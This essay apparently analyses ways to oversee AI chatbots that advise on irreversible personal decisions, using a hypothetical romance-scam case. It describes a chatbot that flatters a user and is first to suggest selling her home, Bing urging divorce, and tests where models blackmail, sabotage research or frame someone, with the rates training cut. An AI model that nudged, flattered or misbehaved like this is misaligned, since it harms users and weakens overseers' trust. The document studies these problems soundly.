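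Researchers could measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both models several hundred cases with known answers. If the second model errs no more often on the cases the first got wrong than on the rest, its review is an independent check for cases of that kind, but it adds little if it errs far more often on them.

Even two models with independent errors would share the weakness of relying on Marta's account. The Dutch consultant reads the records and also meets the patient. A second model could likewise question Marta directly, without showing her the first model's answer. It might ask whether she has ever seen the man on a live video call, which may never have come up in seven months of messages about visas.

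A copy of the same model is a useful check on a long conversation, but a company should not call it independent. In *Mortier*, the European Court of Human Rights objected to rules that let a doctor take part in reviewing a case he had handled. A developer that uses one copy of a model to approve another's advice has a similar problem.

### Reading a sample of conversations

Dutch review committees know that the patient died but rely largely on doctors' accounts of what was said beforehand. Reviewers of a chatbot, by contrast, could read all of its advice but would seldom know whether the user followed it or what happened afterward.

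A purely random sample would also be inefficient. At the rates Sharma and colleagues found, 10,000 conversations would include one to ten with severe potential to distort the user's actions. Reviewers could instead sample 1,000 conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 80 of which would have at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

Neither sample would reveal much about Marta, because each of her conversations looks harmless on its own. Reviewers would have to sample people instead. They could ask 2,000 long-term users for permission to read six months of messages, then interview them a year later about what they had decided and whether they regretted it. People embarrassed about an online romance might refuse, so the results would probably understate the problem. The sister and the man also appear in Marta's messages, and neither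 would have agreed to let strangers read about them.

Developers already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies Claude's effect on how people think, work and relate to one another, interviews users and supports outside researchers. Such work can find problems that outsiders would not know to look for. But a company can limit what outsiders find by choosing which data to release. A regulator could draw the sample itself, have its reviewers work on the company's computers so that no messages leave them, and publish the results without the company's permission.

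### Investigating deaths and serious losses

People harmed by an AI adviser currently have trouble finding out what went wrong. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis of four realistic scenarios. The analysis was done by the law firm AWO and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where Smakman works. In one scenario, an assistant manages a user's purchases and investments against his financial interests. The lawyers struggled to find an effective route to compensation in any scenario. British data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of how an assistant acted in their own case.

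A coroner with the power to demand transcripts could close part of this gap. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites a precedent involving an older kind of AI, in which a British coroner found that a recommender system had contributed to a teenager's death. The system had shown the teenager more than 20,000 images and videos about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest.

Knowing when to investigate would be harder. A company may not know that a user has died, and a coroner may not know that the person used a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only by searching his devices. Coroners could ask about chatbots in every suspected suicide, as they might ask about alcohol. For a loss like the one Marta risks, a fraud report to her bank could prompt an investigation.

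Investigators would also depend on developers for some of the evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), by the leader of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, explains that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking". This is getting harder to tell from a model's output, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In a case about personal advice, however, the words that reached the user matter most, and a coroner can read those without special tools.

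Investigators open the private records of relatively few people and can be fully independent of the developer. They can show how an adviser failed in a particular case, as the Ontario committee did for Mrs. B. Measuring how often an adviser fails requires a sample that includes people who came to no harm, so investigations and sampling work better together.

### Who suggests the irreversible step first

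An initiation rule would bar a chatbot from being the first to suggest an irreversible step. Victoria imposes such a rule on doctors, but it is hard to tell whether they have complied because most consultations are not recorded. With a chatbot, searching the transcript would usually show whether it had complied.

Someone who searched Marta's conversations with the chatbot would find that in the second month, when she was thinking of a long holiday, she asked how people afford to live abroad. The chatbot replied that her house was her largest asset and that selling it would give her "a clean start". She had not mentioned selling before, so an initiation rule would have prohibited that suggestion.

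Some suggestions are hard to defend. Krook cites a case in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then encouraged him to divorce his wife. But a strict rule against such suggestions would also block good advice. A widower who cannot afford to heat a five-bedroom house might be much better off in a smaller one, but may never have considered moving. A woman who asks how to stop making her husband angry may need to hear that she could leave him. In the experiment with AI-generated future selves, some people chose an option that the system had added.

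A narrower rule could let the chatbot mention an irreversible step but not be the first to recommend it. The chatbot would also have to describe any reversible alternatives, as some Australian states require doctors who raise assisted dying to discuss palliative care. In Marta's case, it could have listed selling the house alongside letting it for a year or going for three months. A chatbot could still favour one option by describing it more warmly, but reviewers could check the transcripts for this. The rule would need an exception for users in danger, because a woman whose husband has tried to strangle her needs a clear recommendation to get to safety.

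Suicide needs a stricter rule, that a chatbot never suggests it. Lawful assisted dying is more difficult because a chatbot, unlike a doctor who knows the patient's diagnosis, cannot tell whether a user who says she has six months to live is dying or suicidal. Chatbots therefore have good reason to wait until the user asks about it, even where doctors may raise it first. The drawback, as in Victoria, is that some dying people will never learn that the option exists.

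### Presuming undue influence

Unlike an initiation rule, which limits what a chatbot may say, a presumption of undue influence would apply after a decision and make the company show that the user had acted freely. Someone who confides in a companion app every night could often prove the relationship of trust that *Etridge* requires. *Etridge* also requires a transaction that calls for explanation, and this requirement is harder to apply to a company.

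The companies have an interest in keeping users. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness increases engagement and revenue, as it does on social media. OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for. But OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery could also make users return more often.

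This interest explains some decisions much better than others. The presumption would make sense if a companion app persuaded Marta to buy an expensive lifetime subscription or to leave the company money in her will. The company might also gain if the app persuaded her to give up her therapist and confide only in the app, but a court could not easily undo that. A presumption against the company would make little sense for the sale of her house, from which the company gains nothing, and a presumption against the man might be impossible to enforce.

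Independent advice could rebut the presumption if it met conditions like those in *Etridge*. The adviser would have to speak to Marta away from the app, have no financial tie to the company, know roughly what advice she had been getting from the app, and make sure she felt able to say no. Neither a message in the app recommending independent advice nor a second model from the same company would be enough. A rival company's chatbot would have no tie to the first company, but the rival may also profit from keeping her as a user, and its chatbot would have only the information she typed. Marta's sister knows her far better but would not be independent if she hoped to inherit the house. For a large gift or a will, the adviser should probably be a solicitor, but a solicitor's fee would be out of proportion for a monthly subscription.

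The presumption of undue influence might be most useful for obtaining evidence. Smakman points out that a British claimant may have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care that is still poorly defined. Heavy reliance on an assistant may even weaken a claim, because courts can expect users to have tried to limit their losses. Under the presumption, the same reliance would strengthen the claim, and the company would have to produce its records to answer it.

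Companies might respond by cutting off their most dependent users, as Miers and Yeh fear they will under other kinds of liability. To reduce this risk, a law could limit the presumption to transactions that benefit the company or its commercial partners. In other cases the company would only have to hand over the conversation.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI has published rules for personal decisions since at least August 2025. That month, its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that people were bringing "deeply personal decisions" to ChatGPT. Three weeks earlier, the company had said that ChatGPT should be "guiding—not deciding" when users face personal challenges. For example, it said ChatGPT should respond to "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, rather than giving an answer.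 The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

This rule is sensible for someone undecided, but it can fail in two ways. A woman who describes serious violence should get more than a list of pros and cons, and people who drift into a decision may never ask the question that triggers the rule. Marta, for example, asks which visa she needs, so ChatGPT could follow the rule for seven months without helping her think about whether to go.

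The current rules could deal with her case better. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part on context covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's interpretation of what a person wants. A model that followed it could identify the visa, the valuation and the quarrel with the sister as parts of one decision.

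The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to paternalism. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, it can raise these points with someone who might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

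He considers the document solid but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example has this weakness, since most people would welcome the warning. Marta has already rejected the warning from her sister, and the passage does not settle how often a chatbot should repeat it. Users can also explicitly override some of the principles. If those include the relevant ones, she could tell the chatbot to stop asking about the man and help with the forms.

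Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Judgment based on character should adapt better than specific rules to cases nobody foresaw, but rules are easier for an outside reviewer to check.

### How the training works and whether it generalises

A published rule has no effect until training changes the model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic uses examples of advice in this training. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write scenarios in which a user asks for help with a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem. Claude improved each scenario and drafted a reply. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to follow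 that section as closely as possible. The researchers trained a model on the results.

The effect was measured with fictional tests in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. The advice examples did as well as that larger set with about 1/28 as much text, although they looked nothing like the tests. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

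The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A chatbot trained on questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" may therefore learn to handle them well and still move Marta closer to the sale with each form it helps her complete.

These results are encouraging but do not show that Claude gives better advice on irreversible decisions. The tests measured whether an AI would itself do something unethical, and did not involve users making decisions. The advice examples concerned people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, whereas Marta's plan breaks no rule and mainly puts her own future at risk. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also say that they ran the experiments mostly on small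 and medium-sized models and do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic and are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the benefit depended on the kind of training. Good behaviour in one sort of conversation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another, so a developer that wants to know how its chatbot treats people like Marta has to test that directly.

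### Testing months of conversation

OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations with many turns. Doctors are well placed to judge replies to someone in distress. A test of advice about selling a home would also need fraud investigators, and one about leaving a partner would need people who work with victims of domestic abuse.

An AI model could test a chatbot by playing the user over several hundred messages spread across simulated months. The most informative scenarios would come in pairs that look alike but call for different advice. In one, a woman wants to leave a husband who controls her money and has hurt her. In the other, a woman calls her husband controlling because he asked why she is sending their savings to someone she met online. Using both scenarios would show whether a chatbot always supports the user or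 always urges caution, since either habit would fail one of the women.

Scorers could record who first mentioned the irreversible step, whether the chatbot raised a reversible alternative before the user committed, and whether it discouraged her from talking to other people. They could also check whether it kept returning to the subject after she had heard the objections and decided. The developer should not see the scenarios beforehand, or it could train the chatbot on very similar ones and raise the score without much improving its behavior elsewhere.

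If a chatbot passed all 300 of these conversations, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%. At two million serious conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 20,000 failures daily. Simulated users may also be more forthcoming than real ones, who leave out embarrassing facts. Reviewers would need to compare the tests with sampled real conversations to find out whether a good score predicts how the chatbot performs with real users.

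### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union has gone further than most jurisdictions in trying to outlaw manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans several uses of AI, two of which involve influencing people's decisions.

The first covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, again with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour and causing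 significant harm.

An app that told lonely users their families had stopped loving them, to get them to spend their savings on it, could well break the first ban. Marta's chatbot probably would not, even if she lived in the EU. It encouraged her, answered her questions and agreed with her too readily. Losing the house would be significant harm, but friendly encouragement is hard to call a purposefully manipulative technique, and she might have sold without it. The second ban does not clearly apply either, since she is a 57-year-old homeowner with no disability. If the man used an AI model to write his messages, that use would fit the first ban much better than her chatbot's behavior does.

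Article 5 thus does not prohibit most ordinary advice, including advice that is honest but bad. This is partly deliberate, because a law that banned every influential mistake would make it risky to offer any advice. But Krook argues that it also leaves a serious gap. Although the Act covers harm that builds up over time, he thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long manipulative conversations, in which a chatbot may reinforce someone's low mood over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant.

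The Act also has transparency rules, but Krook doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them, because people can become attached to a system they know is artificial. He also cites evidence that such labels can increase trust. Marta has never thought her chatbot was human. Britain has no AI-specific law, so she would have to rely on the general law, which Smakman found patchy.

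### Marta's decision and the charge of paternalism

Marta has capacity and owns the house. A critic could fairly ask why a software company should question her plans at all, since it is not her guardian and knows less about her life than she does.

The chatbot has encouraged her for seven months and written some of her messages, so the company would still be influencing her if it left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot can tell her about a trial visit, or decline to be the first to recommend a sale, without taking any choice away from her. Sampled reviews and tests do not restrict her either.

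A compulsory hold on Marta's money restricts her, and a company should admit that it is mildly paternalistic. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill allowed that someone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may cross. A hold is defensible on the same ground if it is short, gives Marta information she may lack, and ends when she decides, but not if it lasts until she gives the answer the company wants.

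Safeguards can also be insulting, especially when they depend on who someone is. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that blanket restrictions take away support that helps some people and may send users to less regulated systems. They also argue that special rules for groups such as older adults stigmatise members of those groups and miss people who belong to no listed group. They propose responding to situations instead. One of their five types of situation concerns autonomy, and its signs include handing over consequential choices, seeking confirmation and appearing to be coerced.

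Marta belongs to no obvious group but shows at least the second of these signs. The approach is promising, but it is a philosophical framework and does not establish how reliably a model could recognise such situations. Because false alarms would be common, the model's response should be easy for the user to ignore. The chatbot could state its concern once, clearly, and raise it again only if something important changed.

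In April, Marta accepts an offer on the house and tells her AI agent to send the man the proceeds when the sale completes. The agent holds the transfer, explains how romance fraud usually works, and suggests that she visit him first. When she proposes a visit, he writes that he will be working offshore until July and needs the money before then. She asks for a video call, and he says his camera is broken. She rings her sister, and the next morning she cancels the transfer.

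She does not cancel the sale. Over those seven months she has realized she is tired of the house and wants to live somewhere warm, with or without him. She rents a flat by the sea for the winter, keeps the money in her own account, and plans to buy there in the spring if she still likes it. The chatbot helps her with the visa, though her sister thinks this plan is foolish too.
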